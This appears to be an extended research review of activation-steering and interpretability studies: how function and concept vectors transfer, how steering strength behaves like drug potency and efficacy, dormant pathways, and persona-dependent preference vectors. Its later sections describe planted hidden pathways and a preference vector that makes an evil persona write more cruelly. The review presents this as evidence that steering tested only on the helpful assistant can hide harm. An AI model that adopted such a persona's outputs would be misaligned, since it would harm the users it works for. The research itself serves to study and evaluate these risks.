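Concept vectors are more general than function vectors, but they have almost no effect on a prompt without examples, where a function vector can still start the task. They seem to work only when the prompt already contains the relation and the model has to choose between it and another. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) found that concept vectors worked best at ten times their natural size, while function vectors needed no scaling.

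It isn't clear what the heads behind concept vectors normally do. They may detect the relation while other heads carry it out, or they may be a backup that the model rarely needs. When Opiełka and colleagues patched heads from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones, the function vector heads still had the largest effect. The 2025 study also found that Llama could form the correct concept vector and still give the wrong answer. Both results fit the prediction that a model can encode a relation without applying it.

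Concept vectors also depend on how many examples are in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-70B, they grouped largely by format when the prompt had one example, but began to group by relation when it had two. This loosely resembles the experiments in which people who compared two stories were more likely to use what the stories had in common.

### Does the wording of the question matter?

Switching from open-ended to multiple-choice questions changes the form of the correct answer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) made a smaller change, rewording the question while keeping the answer the same. The study covers six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 12 tasks, each with eight templates. The antonym templates include "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?"

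Nadaf built a vector from each of eight templates and tested it on the other seven, giving 56 ordered pairs per task, 672 per model and 4,032 in total. Each vector is the average residual stream on 15 prompts with worked examples minus the average on 15 prompts without them. These are also called function vectors, but they don't come from selected attention heads.

The table shows how often steering produced the right answer in Llama-3.1-8B.

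| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 74% | 74% |
| Capital of a country | 67% | 63% |
| Past tense | 89% | 79% |
| Plural | 85% | 89% |
| English to Spanish | 83% | 66% |
| First letter | 36% | 34% |

Apart from translation, the tasks lose little or nothing. Template style made no significant difference in any of the six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, vectors worked 42% of the time between templates of the same style, such as two questions, and 44% of the time between templates of different styles. Vectors that failed on other templates had usually been weak on their own template too.

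A vector's direction was a poor guide to whether it would transfer. Once Nadaf accounted for the task, how closely two templates' vectors aligned explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in transfer. So the right angles between function vectors from different formats don't by themselves show that transfer will fail. The bracket after "salty" is much better evidence of failure.

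These transfer rates may not show that the vector carries the relation, because every template already names the task. A model can infer the relation "opposite of" from "antonym(salty) =" without a vector. The vector may only make the model answer immediately with one word, and a vector from any template could do that. Consistent with this, steering worked best on tasks that the models could already do fairly well without examples. Adding an antonym vector to a synonym template would test whether the vector carries the relation.

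Nadaf recorded predictions before running the experiments, and several failed:

- Tasks that work on letters were supposed to be nearly impossible to steer. Nadaf expected at most 5% success at putting a word in capitals, and the Llama and Gemma models reached 41–87%. The two Mistral models did stay below 10%. For naming a word's first letter, the prediction was 5–20% and the result was 36–78%.
- Past tenses were supposed to succeed 35–55% of the time and did so 82–98% of the time.
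- For naming the category a thing belongs to, the prediction was 25–45%. The results ranged from 9% in one model to 90% in another, so the type of task said little about whether steering would work.

Nadaf also expected steering to fail wherever the answer was unreadable inside the model. Nadaf tested readability with the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to an earlier layer. In three of 72 combinations of task and model, the answer was readable but steering failed, as Nadaf had expected. In ten others, steering worked even though the answer was unreadable. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, although the correct word was in the lens's top ten for only 6% of countries. A more flexible decoder later found the answer in five of these ten.

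This last failure makes it less likely that the vectors carry the answer. The word-scoring step also turns them into meaningless word fragments. They seem instead to start a computation that later layers complete.

### Do interventions transfer better between related relations?

If shared relations matter, an intervention built for one relation should work better on a similar relation than on an unrelated one. Zheng and Shi (2026) measured this in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* for contextual entrainment, a problem where a model becomes more likely to repeat words from earlier in the prompt. For example, the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" makes the model more likely to answer "Tokyo".

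For each of 19 relations, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for the 80 attention heads whose removal did most to restore the model's preference for the right answer. To test transfer, they switched off the same 80 heads while the model answered questions about another relation. The relations form four families. Colour and shape, for instance, are both attributes, while "capital of" and "workplace of" are both associations.

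The basic score, recovery, is the share of the right answer's lost lead that the intervention restores. If the sentence about Japan reduces Beijing's lead over Tokyo by 2 units, and removing the heads restores 1.5, the recovery is 0.75. A score above 1 means the right answer ends up further ahead than it was without the distracting sentence.

Some relations are easier to repair than others, whichever heads a researcher removes. Zheng and Shi therefore took each recovery score and subtracted the average for all 19 head sets on the same target relation. A centred score of +0.069 means that a set did slightly better than average on its target, not that it repaired 7% of the damage.

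| Where the heads came from | Recovery | Centred score |
|---|---|---|
| A relation in a different family | 0.838 | −0.054 |
| Another relation in the same family | 0.956 | +0.069 |
| The same relation | 1.404 | +0.512 |

The centred scores rise with relatedness, and Zheng and Shi found the same order in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the raw scores, though, even heads from an unrelated family repair 84% of the damage, while random heads repair none. A set chosen on a mixture of all the relations scored 1.464, slightly better than sets chosen for the exact relation. Most of the effect comes from heads that copy from context regardless of the relation.

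The step from different family to same family is small (0.123, 95% interval 0.003 to 0.236) and may have little to do with relations. All five relations in the taxonomy family use templates such as "The sparrow is a kind of bird" and "The apple is a type of fruit", so they share wording as well as a family. Wording matters here, because recovery in this family fell from 1.72 to 0.97 when Zheng and Shi changed the template.

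One could also argue that the taxonomy family contains only one relation, "is a kind of", applied to animals, plants, tools, food and vehicles. The difference between "same relation" and "same family" would then be partly a difference in fillers. The gradient is real, but it could reflect shared relations, shared wording or shared fillers.

Removing the heads chosen for "capital of" also made the model worse at ordinary questions with no distracting sentence. The right answer was among its top three 72% of the time, down from 83%. Removing the heads chosen on the mixture did not cause this drop. A search on one relation apparently picks up some of the heads that the model needs to answer normally.

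### From hours to months

In all these tests, the prompt names the relation or shows examples of it. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, used a relation that the model has to work out for itself. A typical prompt gives two dates for a conference, January 13 and March 13, and leaves the model to complete a second period of the same length that starts on May 13. The model has to find the two-month gap between the first two dates and add it to May to get July. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right month in its top three for 85% of prompts.

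To find where the model represents the gap, Arora and colleagues ran every combination of three months and recorded the vector at the last token. They then split each vector into parts that depend on one month, on a pair of months, or on all three. The part for the pair A and B is

average over all C − overall average − part for A alone − part for B alone

Here is a made-up example with only two months and one number from the vector, already averaged over C.

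| | B = January | B = February |
|---|---|---|
| A = January | 5 | 3 |
| A = February | 2 | 8 |

The overall average is 4.5. The rows average 4 and 5, so A alone contributes −0.5 for January and +0.5 for February. The columns average 3.5 and 5.5, so B alone contributes −1 or +1. Subtracting the overall average and both contributions leaves +2 when the two months are the same and −2 when they differ, so the remainder depends only on the gap between the months.

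The remainder always has this pattern with two months, but not necessarily with twelve. Even with twelve, it still depended mostly on the gap in Llama's middle layers. Removing it from the last token reduced accuracy most at layers 15 to 17 of 32. From about layer 18, the model relied instead on the part that depends on all three months, which by then reflected the answer.

The model also encodes gaps that it doesn't use. Arora and colleagues isolated the parts for B with C and for C with A, and found that they reflect the gaps between those months just as clearly. Yet removing these parts hardly changed accuracy.

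They then tried to move the gap from hours to months, using a second set of prompts about hours, such as "between Monday 1 o'clock and Monday 3 o'clock". In the month prompts, removing the part for January and March lowered the model's accuracy, and inserting the part for 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock restored it.

The inserted part might have contained the numbers 1 and 3 as well as the gap, and those numbers also match January and March. A steering test gives better evidence because Arora and colleagues averaged the hour vectors over all pairs with the same gap, which largely cancels out the individual hours. Adding the average for a six-hour gap and subtracting the average for a two-month gap should change the answer from July to November. The answers shifted in much the same way as when both averages came from months.

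This is good evidence that "so many steps later" is a relation the model can apply to different things. But the two domains are very close, since both run in cycles of twelve and the sentences are almost word for word the same. The hour prompts also suited only the two Llama models, because the other model families split a number such as 12 into separate digits. The part that depends on all three months, which reflects the answer, transferred less reliably, perhaps because it is closer to a particular word than to a relation.

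Sharing may not extend much further than this. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) looked for a concept vector for "next" that covers both lists, where Tuesday follows Monday, and puzzles in which the model must pick out the word after an asterisk. They found none, and the vectors grouped by type of list or puzzle instead. However, "next" may refer to two different relations here, one based on an order the model has memorised and the other on position in the text.

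### Moving an operation between programming languages

Programming allows a much larger change in surface form, because the same computation can look very different in Java and Haskell. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) asked models to write short functions in ten programming languages. Every prompt described the task and ended with the same formatting instruction. The researchers edited the model's stored activations at this shared ending and blocked the model from attending to the parts of the description they wanted to change.

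Christensen and colleagues tried to change which task a model performed, such as making it multiply the digits of a number when the prompt asked for a Java function that adds them. They computed the difference between the model's activations for the two tasks in other programming languages, averaged it across those languages, and added the result to the activations for the Java prompt. The edit succeeded if the model wrote a Java program that passed six tests. In Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, Qwen3.6-27B and RWKV-7, edits from other languages generally recovered most of the effect of edits built in the target language. They could also start from a prompt that specified neither the task nor the language and use separate edits to supply each.

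A whole task such as "add up the digits" is arguably more like a filler than a relation. A further experiment comes closer to relations, because it transfers an operation that can apply to many tasks, such as squaring the result. Christensen and colleagues built each edit from prompts that differed from the target prompt in task, programming language and wording. For example, they might build an edit for squaring from prompts about sums and test it on a prompt about products.

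| Model | Correct programs out of 160 |
|---|---|
| RWKV-7 13B | 111 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 71 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48 |

Random edits and edits for the wrong operation never produced the right program. In RWKV-7, 48 of the 49 failures still visibly included the operation but applied it incorrectly. The relation had transferred, but the model had trouble combining it with the new task. The students in Novick and Holyoak's study had similar trouble adapting a solution.

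Averaging over many sources makes an edit more general, but it can also remove part of the relation. In another experiment, Christensen and colleagues showed a model one program and copied the resulting activations into a prompt that asked for code in a different language. One of the programs adds 1 to each digit of a number and sums the results. With activations from a single example, Gemma-4-31B reproduced this unusual function in 42 of 50 cases. With activations averaged over several languages, it wrote an ordinary digit sum, without the added 1, in all ten target languages.

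The edits also carried over some surface features. Gemma-4-31B writes a loop when the prompt asks for iteration in Java, but when the instruction to iterate came from Haskell activations, it wrote a Java function that calls itself with a running total, which is closer to how Haskell programmers write code. The edits succeeded less often when the source and target prompts described the task in different words.

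These results are close to a best case. Christensen and colleagues chose three of the models because those models did best at writing programs without rereading the description, and the main tests used four tasks that the models could do that way. The same edits mostly failed on Mistral-Small-3.2, which may store the information somewhere else.

### Do shared relations matter more than surface likeness?

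Most of these studies tried an edit on the same relation in different words, but not on a different relation in similar words, so they test only half of the prediction from structure-mapping. The results support that half fairly well. The antonym-to-synonym edit worked in French and Chinese, rewording a question made little difference to Nadaf's vectors, and operations transferred between programming tasks with little surface form in common.

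The main exception is the function vectors in the "salty" example, which failed on a question with the same relation because the answer had to take a different form. "Surface likeness" therefore includes both the wording of the question, which seems to matter little, and the form of the answer, which can matter a great deal. Gentner's theory doesn't make this distinction, perhaps because people who understand an analogy rarely have trouble putting the answer in the right language.

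Zheng and Shi's experiment comes closest to testing a different relation in similar words, since their prompts share a layout across relations. A head set from an unrelated family still recovered about 60% as much as one from the same relation, so much of the effect transferred without a shared relation. But their intervention suppresses copying, and a repeated layout encourages a model to copy, so layout should matter more here than for most edits.

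It also matters whether the prompt already contains the relation. Nadaf's templates name the relation, and concept vectors have little effect unless the prompt includes examples of it. In those cases the edit may only strengthen a relation that was already active in the model. The programming operations are a harder test because nothing in the target prompt mentions squaring. The success rate there ranged from 30% to 69%.

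## What does it mean when an intervention needs more force?

Some edits work in a new setting only after researchers increase their strength. J-lens swaps, for example, gave the right answer more often at double strength. Such an edit may only need more strength in the new setting, or its maximum effect may be lower there, so that no amount of strength makes it work as well as it did before. Pharmacologists have separate terms for these two problems because a larger dose helps only with the first.

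### Potency and efficacy

A drug's potency describes how small a dose produces a given effect, and its efficacy is the largest effect it can produce. The dose that produces half of a drug's maximum effect is its midpoint, or EC50. *Pharmacological principles of intravitreal drug therapy and their implications for clinical practice* (Ezzine, Gale and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical drugs. Drug A is more potent because it has a lower EC50, while drug B has more efficacy because its maximum effect is larger.

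The same terms work for steering, with strength in place of dose. Suppose an edit's success rate follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

success = ceiling / (1 + e^(−3(α − m)))

Here α is the strength, m is the midpoint, and the slope of 3 sets how steeply success rises.

| Setting | Midpoint | Ceiling | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 100% | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |
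| Lower potency | 2 | 100% | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Lower efficacy | 1 | 40% | 20% | 38% | 39.9% |

At strength 1, the edit with lower potency appears to fail almost completely, and the one with lower efficacy looks better. By strength 3, the lower-potency edit has nearly the same effect as the original, but the lower-efficacy edit does not match it at any strength.

Testing at one strength can't distinguish these cases. An edit that succeeds 20% of the time at strength 1 could have a ceiling of 40% and a midpoint of 1, or a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of about 1.46. At strength 3, the first would succeed 40% of the time and the second 99%.

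A midpoint alone can also mislead, because it is relative to the curve's own maximum. *Quantification of signal amplification for receptors* gives the example of a drug that can produce only 60% of the full response, so its midpoint is the dose that produces 30%. In the table, the edit with lower efficacy has the same midpoint as the original, although its success rate never reaches 50%.

### The same vector in chat and in an agent

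Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured whole curves for one steering vector in chat and in an agent setting. The vector, derived from ordinary chat prompts, makes models refuse requests more often. In the agent setting, the same requests came with formatting instructions and descriptions of dummy tools, and the model could work over several turns. Each test used about 200 requests.

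| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |

The units of strength differ between models, so only the last column can be compared across models. As an agent, Llama needed about a fifth more strength, while Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma needed over a third less. The small change in Qwen2.5-3B could be chance. The fitted ceilings in the two settings agreed to within about 1.3 percentage points, so the main change was in potency. But a refusal rate can't exceed 100%, and if both curves level off near that limit, the ceilings would agree even if the vector were much more effective in one setting.

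Researchers often summarise transfer with a gain ratio, the effect in the new setting divided by the effect in the original one, but this ratio depends on the strength of the intervention. In the worked example, the ratio for the edit with lower potency is 0.09 at strength 1, 0.52 at strength 2 and 0.95 at strength 3, even though only the strength changes. Pinto found the same problem in real models. As the strength increased, the ratio went from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama and from 10.05 to 0.84 in Qwen2.5-7B. It was 1.00 for Llama at strength 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B at strength 53. Someone who tested only those strengths would conclude that the vector transferred almost perfectly in both models, and would miss that their midpoints had moved in opposite directions.

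For Llama and the two Qwen models, moving the curve sideways explained the difference between settings better than stretching it vertically. The curves still differ in shape, though. In the agent setting, Llama needed 1.25 more units of strength to reach 10% of the full response and 0.78 more to reach 90%.

The evidence that midpoints can move in either direction is fairly weak, because only Llama needed clearly more strength as an agent. When Pinto left out the strengths at which steering had stopped being reliable, Llama's estimated shift was still positive, but its 95% interval just included zero. The chat prompt also contained an instruction to comply, which the agent prompt lacked. This difference might partly explain why Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma refused more readily as agents, but it would make Llama's shift more surprising.

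### Where the curve comes from

Pinto draws on *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026), which develops a theory for a simplified language model. The model turns each context into one vector and multiplies it by a matrix to score every word. It has perfectly learned the word frequencies in its training data. The steering vector is the average vector for contexts with a concept minus the average for contexts without it.

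In this model, steering multiplies each word's probability by a factor and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

new probability of a word ∝ old probability × e^(αM)

M measures how much more likely the word is in contexts with the concept than in contexts without it, as an average difference in log probability. If there are only two possible answers, the formula becomes

log odds of the new answer = b + kα

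Here b is the log odds of the new answer before steering, and k is how much each unit of steering strength α raises them. The new answer reaches 50% when α = −b/k, so an edit can need more strength because the new answer starts out less likely or because each unit of strength has less effect.

| Starting log odds (b) | Push (k) | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
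| −3 | 3 | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |
| −6 | 3 | 0.2% | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| −3 | 1.5 | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% |

The last two rows have the same midpoint for different reasons, and you can tell the reasons apart by looking at the rest of the curve. A low starting probability moves the curve sideways, while a weak push stretches it. Birardi and Paulo gave low starting probability as the reason some US states barely worked as targets.

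With more than two words, the theory predicts that a concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger, but that the probability of most individual words rises and then falls. Only the words most strongly tied to the concept keep rising. A vector for joy might first make "happy" more likely and then replace it with "ecstatic". Most tests of swaps count only one particular answer. If "Sacramento" peaks at 40% because stronger steering makes "California" more likely, the edit has low efficacy for that answer, though its efficacy for the concept may be high.

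Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derived how steering affects the model's predictions on ordinary text. At small strengths, prediction error grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the added error. At very large strengths, a real transformer's output depends only on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt, because the added vector outweighs everything else and the final layer rescales its input.

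They tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. The curves for concepts were mostly S-shaped, but some deviated because punctuation became the most likely next token and the text broke down. The peaks for single words and the growing prediction error appeared in all the models.

### Four causes of extra force

The theory has a single starting probability and a single push, but several things inside a real model can affect them.

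One is a weak overlap between roles, as in the earlier calculation with Smolensky's scheme, where halving the overlap doubled the strength needed.

An intervention may also need more force because part of the original concept remains after the edit. If Texas is still represented at other tokens or in directions that the edit doesn't change, the signal for California has to be stronger than what remains of the signal for Texas.

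A third possibility is that the chosen direction has little effect on later layers. Researchers can measure this with the gradient w, which gives the change in the answer's log odds for a small change in each number of the activation. Adding a steering vector v then changes the log odds by roughly w·v. A vector at 60 degrees to w has half the effect of a vector of the same length along w, so it needs about twice the strength. J-lens vectors don't show how much a direction affects the answer to a given question, because *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages their effects over many texts, and the effect on one question may differ from that average.

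Finally, activations differ in size. Transformer layers rescale their inputs, so a fixed vector has less influence when it is added to a larger activation. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports that activation size varies between models and between layers of the same model, and that this affects the strength required. Differences in activation size probably explain most of the gap between Gemma's midpoint of 2,320 and Llama's of 4.8, though Pinto found that dividing by activation size doesn't make models fully comparable.

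| Cause | Measurement | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak overlap between roles | Build a second edit for the same concept in the new question | The second edit needs only normal strength |
| The original concept competes | Set the strengths of removal and insertion separately | More removal reduces the insertion needed |
| Later layers hardly read the direction | Compute w·v in the original question and the new one | The push is weak in both |
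| Larger activations | Express strength as a share of the activation's length | The two curves line up |

Weak overlap would also make w·v small in the new question, but not in the original one. The double-strength J-lens swaps can't separate the effects of removal and insertion because they doubled both. The published Byzantine Empire results include none of these measurements, so any of the four causes could explain why the Byzantine Empire needed a larger injection than California.

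Pinto tested three simple explanations for the shift between chat and agent settings, and all three fail for Llama:

- Llama's activations were about 11% shorter in the agent setting. A fixed vector should therefore have had more influence there, but Llama needed more strength.
- Before steering, its activations pointed further away from refusal in chat (a cosine of −0.33 with the steering vector) than in the agent setting (−0.18). On this basis, it should have needed about 40% less strength as an agent.
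- Each unit of strength moved the activations 19% further along the steering direction in the agent setting, which should also have reduced the strength needed.

That makes it more plausible that later layers read something different in the two settings. Pinto also measured how far the vector shifts Llama's next word towards refusal, and the result supports the same conclusion. The shift was far above the noise in chat but indistinguishable from it in the agent setting. However, agents often begin with formatting rather than an answer, so the next word may come too early to show a refusal.

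### When more force gives the right answer for the wrong reason

Increasing an edit's strength can also make it succeed in a way that reveals little about how the model normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions often produce activations unlike any the model produces naturally. They note that some experiments in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* multiplied features by as much as 15. Such activations can be harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but they can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

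Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how. It reads four numbers and answers "A" if any of its three units is active, and "B" otherwise. One unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and becomes active only if the result is above zero. None of the natural inputs activates it:

| Natural input | Answer | Result for this unit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | A | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | A | 0 |
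| (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | −1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | B | −2 |

Subtracting the average for B from the average for A gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now answers "A", but only because the normally silent unit outputs 0.5. The steering vector works as intended, but we can't learn from this how the network recognises A.

Adding the vector to the second B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which changes the answer through a unit that natural A inputs also use. Doubling the vector, a case Grant and colleagues don't work out, gives (1, 1, 1, 0), and the normally silent unit becomes active here too. So an edit can act through the normal route at one strength and partly through an abnormal route at a higher strength.

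This can also keep an edit from transferring. In a longer version of the example, the same edit gives the intended answer in one context and an unrelated third answer in another, because the abnormal activity adds to a signal from the context. Testing the edit in a single context wouldn't reveal the failure.

### Dormant pathways

Concern about such routes goes back to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), which showed that a direction can appear to carry a concept by combining two unrelated parts. One part varies with the concept, but nothing later in the network uses it. The other could change the answer but normally stays constant, which makes it a dormant pathway.

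Suppose the first number in an activation is −1 for Texas and 1 for California, and later layers ignore it. The second number is always 0, but raising it would make the model answer "Sacramento". A researcher picks a direction that combines the two numbers equally and copies California's value along it into the Texas run. This changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model answers "Sacramento". Copying California's whole activation, (1, 0), leaves the model's original answer unchanged, so copying part of the activation has a larger effect than copying all of it.

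Makelov and colleagues found real examples inside MLP layers and argued that edits to the residual stream are less prone to the problem. Researchers still disagree about how often it occurs. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied it by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful edits depended on them.

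More force did recruit these pathways. Liu and Chen trained directions on the original models, planted the pathways, and then applied the directions at 0.2 to 4 times their normal strength. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", planted pathways that push individual units outside their normal range supplied most of the effect in 39–63% of successes in the two Pythia models. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the share was at most 3%.

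In models without planted pathways, the problem seemed rare. At most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions, including ordinary steering at up to five times normal strength, relied on units outside their normal range. However, the tasks were simple choices between two words, and the check would miss nearly all pathways that depend on unusual combinations. I'd therefore treat dormant pathways as a real possibility for strong edits, but not as the default explanation.

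### When the text falls apart

Strong steering can also make the output incoherent, and scoring only the coherent answers can hide this. In Pinto's study, only 23% of OLMo-2-7B's answers were coherent in the agent setting at strength 30, and nearly all of those were refusals. At strength 43, only 2 of 200 answers were coherent, and the measured effect fell to zero. The fitted curve put the midpoint at 37.1 in the agent setting, compared with 16.7 in chat, which looks like a large loss of potency. But the strength at which the measured points first crossed 50% shifted in the opposite direction. Pinto excluded this case from the main results.

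Incoherent output can make transfer look better or worse than it is. At very large steering strengths the prompt stops mattering, so a vector for California may produce words related to California after any question. A test that checks only for those words would show perfect transfer.

### Which controls help?

The most common control is a random direction with the same length as the steering vector, added at the same tokens and layers. Researchers should test several random directions at every strength, because a disturbance that does nothing at strength 1 may change many answers at strength 10. Pinto used at least five per model in both settings. This control shows whether the size of the disturbance explains the edit's success. It can't rule out that the edit activates a dormant pathway, which a random direction would probably miss, or that it pushes the model towards everything Californian.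 An edit for another state at the same strength is a stricter comparison, because it should produce that state's capital rather than Sacramento.

When a method swaps or patches only part of an activation, researchers should also copy the whole activation from the other run for comparison. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made this comparison for directions trained to change the model's answer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one such direction moved the answer to a question about a film review three times as far as copying the whole final activation did. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the remaining parts must have a combined effect of −2. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the model's normal change in output instead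 of rewarding ever larger changes. A larger effect alone is therefore not better evidence that a trained direction carries the concept.

An edited activation's distance from natural ones can be misleading. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that edits that succeeded through planted pathways were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. A better check was to limit each unit in later layers to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This separated the two kinds of success well when individual units had left their normal range, with scores of 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. It was much less reliable for unusual combinations of normal values.

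Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the text starts to break down and searching only below it. To compare settings, researchers would need to find this limit in each one and report the share of coherent answers alongside the success rate. If the text in the new setting starts to break down before the success rate levels off, the highest success rate the edit could reach there remains unknown.

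## Does steering a preference or an emotion depend on whose it is?

Preferences and emotions belong to someone, unlike a fact such as Austin being the capital of Texas. A language model can write as many different characters, which researchers call personas, and its usual persona is a helpful assistant. Suppose a steering vector makes the assistant more eager to do a task. If a prompt then tells the model to play a cruel character, the same vector might make that character more eager to do the task, make him more cruel, or do nothing.

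Testing this requires a vector that represents wanting something, regardless of what is wanted. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for one in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

### Measuring what a model prefers

Gilg and colleagues collected 6,000 tasks, including everyday requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They offered the model two tasks at a time, recorded which one it chose, and used these choices to fit a utility for each task. Utility is higher for tasks the model chooses more readily. Their method assumes that a task's appeal varies randomly around its utility. For example, if the difference in appeal between two tasks has a standard deviation of 1 and one task's utility is 1 point higher, the model chooses that task 84% of the time.

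They then trained a linear probe, a direction w chosen so that w·h predicts a task's utility, where h is the residual stream at the end of the prompt. On held-out tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.95 in Qwen. Because w is a direction in the model's activations, it can also serve as a steering vector. Gilg and colleagues call it the preference vector.

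A probe could predict preferences well just by recognising topics. If a model likes writing fiction and dislikes helping with fraud, detecting fiction and fraud is enough. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a similar probe on a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a vector describing its content. The preference probe predicted preferences better than this one in both models tested, and the gap was larger on topics that neither probe had seen in training.

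They also removed the preference direction from Gemma's activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe predicted utilities about as well as the original on familiar topics but far worse on unfamiliar ones. Several directions therefore carry information about Gemma's topic preferences, but the preference vector is the one that generalises to new topics.

### The same task under another persona

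A stricter check keeps the task the same and changes who is doing it. Gilg and colleagues paired about 500 harmful requests with harmless versions and compared the probe's scores. For Gemma's default assistant, the gap (harmful minus harmless) was −4.52. With a prompt casting Gemma as Damien Kross, a man who takes pleasure in suffering, the gap became +1.15. The text encoder's scores distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but its gap did not reverse with the same change of persona.

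This reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of a reply that the researchers had written into the prompt. The evil persona only narrowed the gap at the end of the user's message in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen.

The probe's scores also respond to much smaller changes. Gilg and colleagues wrote a ten-sentence biography for the model and changed one sentence so that the character loved or hated a particular subject. They compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks, and the score for the task about that subject shifted the most in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

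To test transfer between characters, they gave Gemma six personas: the evil persona, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They fitted a separate set of utilities for each. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the default assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that tracked only the assistant's utilities would predict the evil persona's worse than chance. The probe trained on the assistant instead predicted them with a correlation of 0.24.

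The transfer is real but weak, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. The average correlation over all pairs of personas was higher, at about 0.44, and for every pair the predictions were better than assuming that the two personas have the same tastes.

The probes were also biased towards the persona that supplied their training data. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one prompted persona and applied it to another, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the first persona's preferences and at only 0.43 with the second's. With the same total number of tasks, training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation with a new persona's preferences from 0.49 to 0.71.

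### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma by adding the assistant's preference vector at the tokens of one task and subtracting it at the tokens of the other. They used strengths of up to 6% of the activations' typical length. Averaged across the six personas, the model chose the steered task about 5% of the time at the strongest negative setting and about 95% at the strongest positive one.

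Steering worked even towards tasks the persona should hate. When the vector favoured a harmless task over a harmful one, Damien Kross usually chose the harmless task. "What this persona wants to do" behaves like a role, and steering sets which task fills it. The role transfers between personas even though they normally prefer quite different tasks.

Success rates this close to 0% and 100% can hide differences between personas. Gilg and colleagues found such differences when they steered only one of the two tasks. When both tasks were harmless, adding the vector to one of them could raise the rate at which the default assistant chose it to only about 50%, but to over 70% under the evil persona. One possible reason is that the assistant already likes both tasks, so there is little room to make either more attractive.

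The vector can steer the evil persona well while predicting its preferences poorly because steering and prediction test different parts of the network. Prediction depends on whether earlier layers record the persona's preferences along the vector's direction, while steering depends on whether later layers use that direction to choose a task. The results suggest that the later step is more widely shared between personas than the earlier one.

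Gilg and colleagues also examined how Gemma stores its choice before answering. They ran each pair of tasks in both orders and patched the vector at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. In a set of 200 prompts, this reversed the choice about 84% of the time. When they replaced both tasks in the second prompt with unrelated ones, the patch still reversed the choice about 31% of the time. Part of the stored choice therefore seems to mean "the second one", much like the positional mechanism in lists, and the rest depends on the particular task.

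### The same vector in a good and a bad character

In the choice experiments, the vector had much the same effect under every persona. The effect varied more between personas when Gemma wrote freely. Gilg and colleagues asked it questions such as what makes a meaningful life, and a blind judge rated the answers for evilness on a scale starting at 1. Under the evil persona, steering at a strength of 3% raised the average rating from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the default assistant, the rating stayed at about 1.02 at every strength.

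The preference vector's effect on free writing depends on the character already in place, so the vector doesn't encode evil as a fixed trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes directions that do control a fixed trait such as "evil", and adding one of those should push any character the same way.

Transfer therefore doesn't make steering safe. An edit that makes a character do more of what it favours can carry over perfectly through that role and still have opposite moral effects, because it would make a kind character behave better but a cruel one behave worse. A developer who tested the vector only on the helpful assistant would see no rise in evilness and might conclude that it was harmless.

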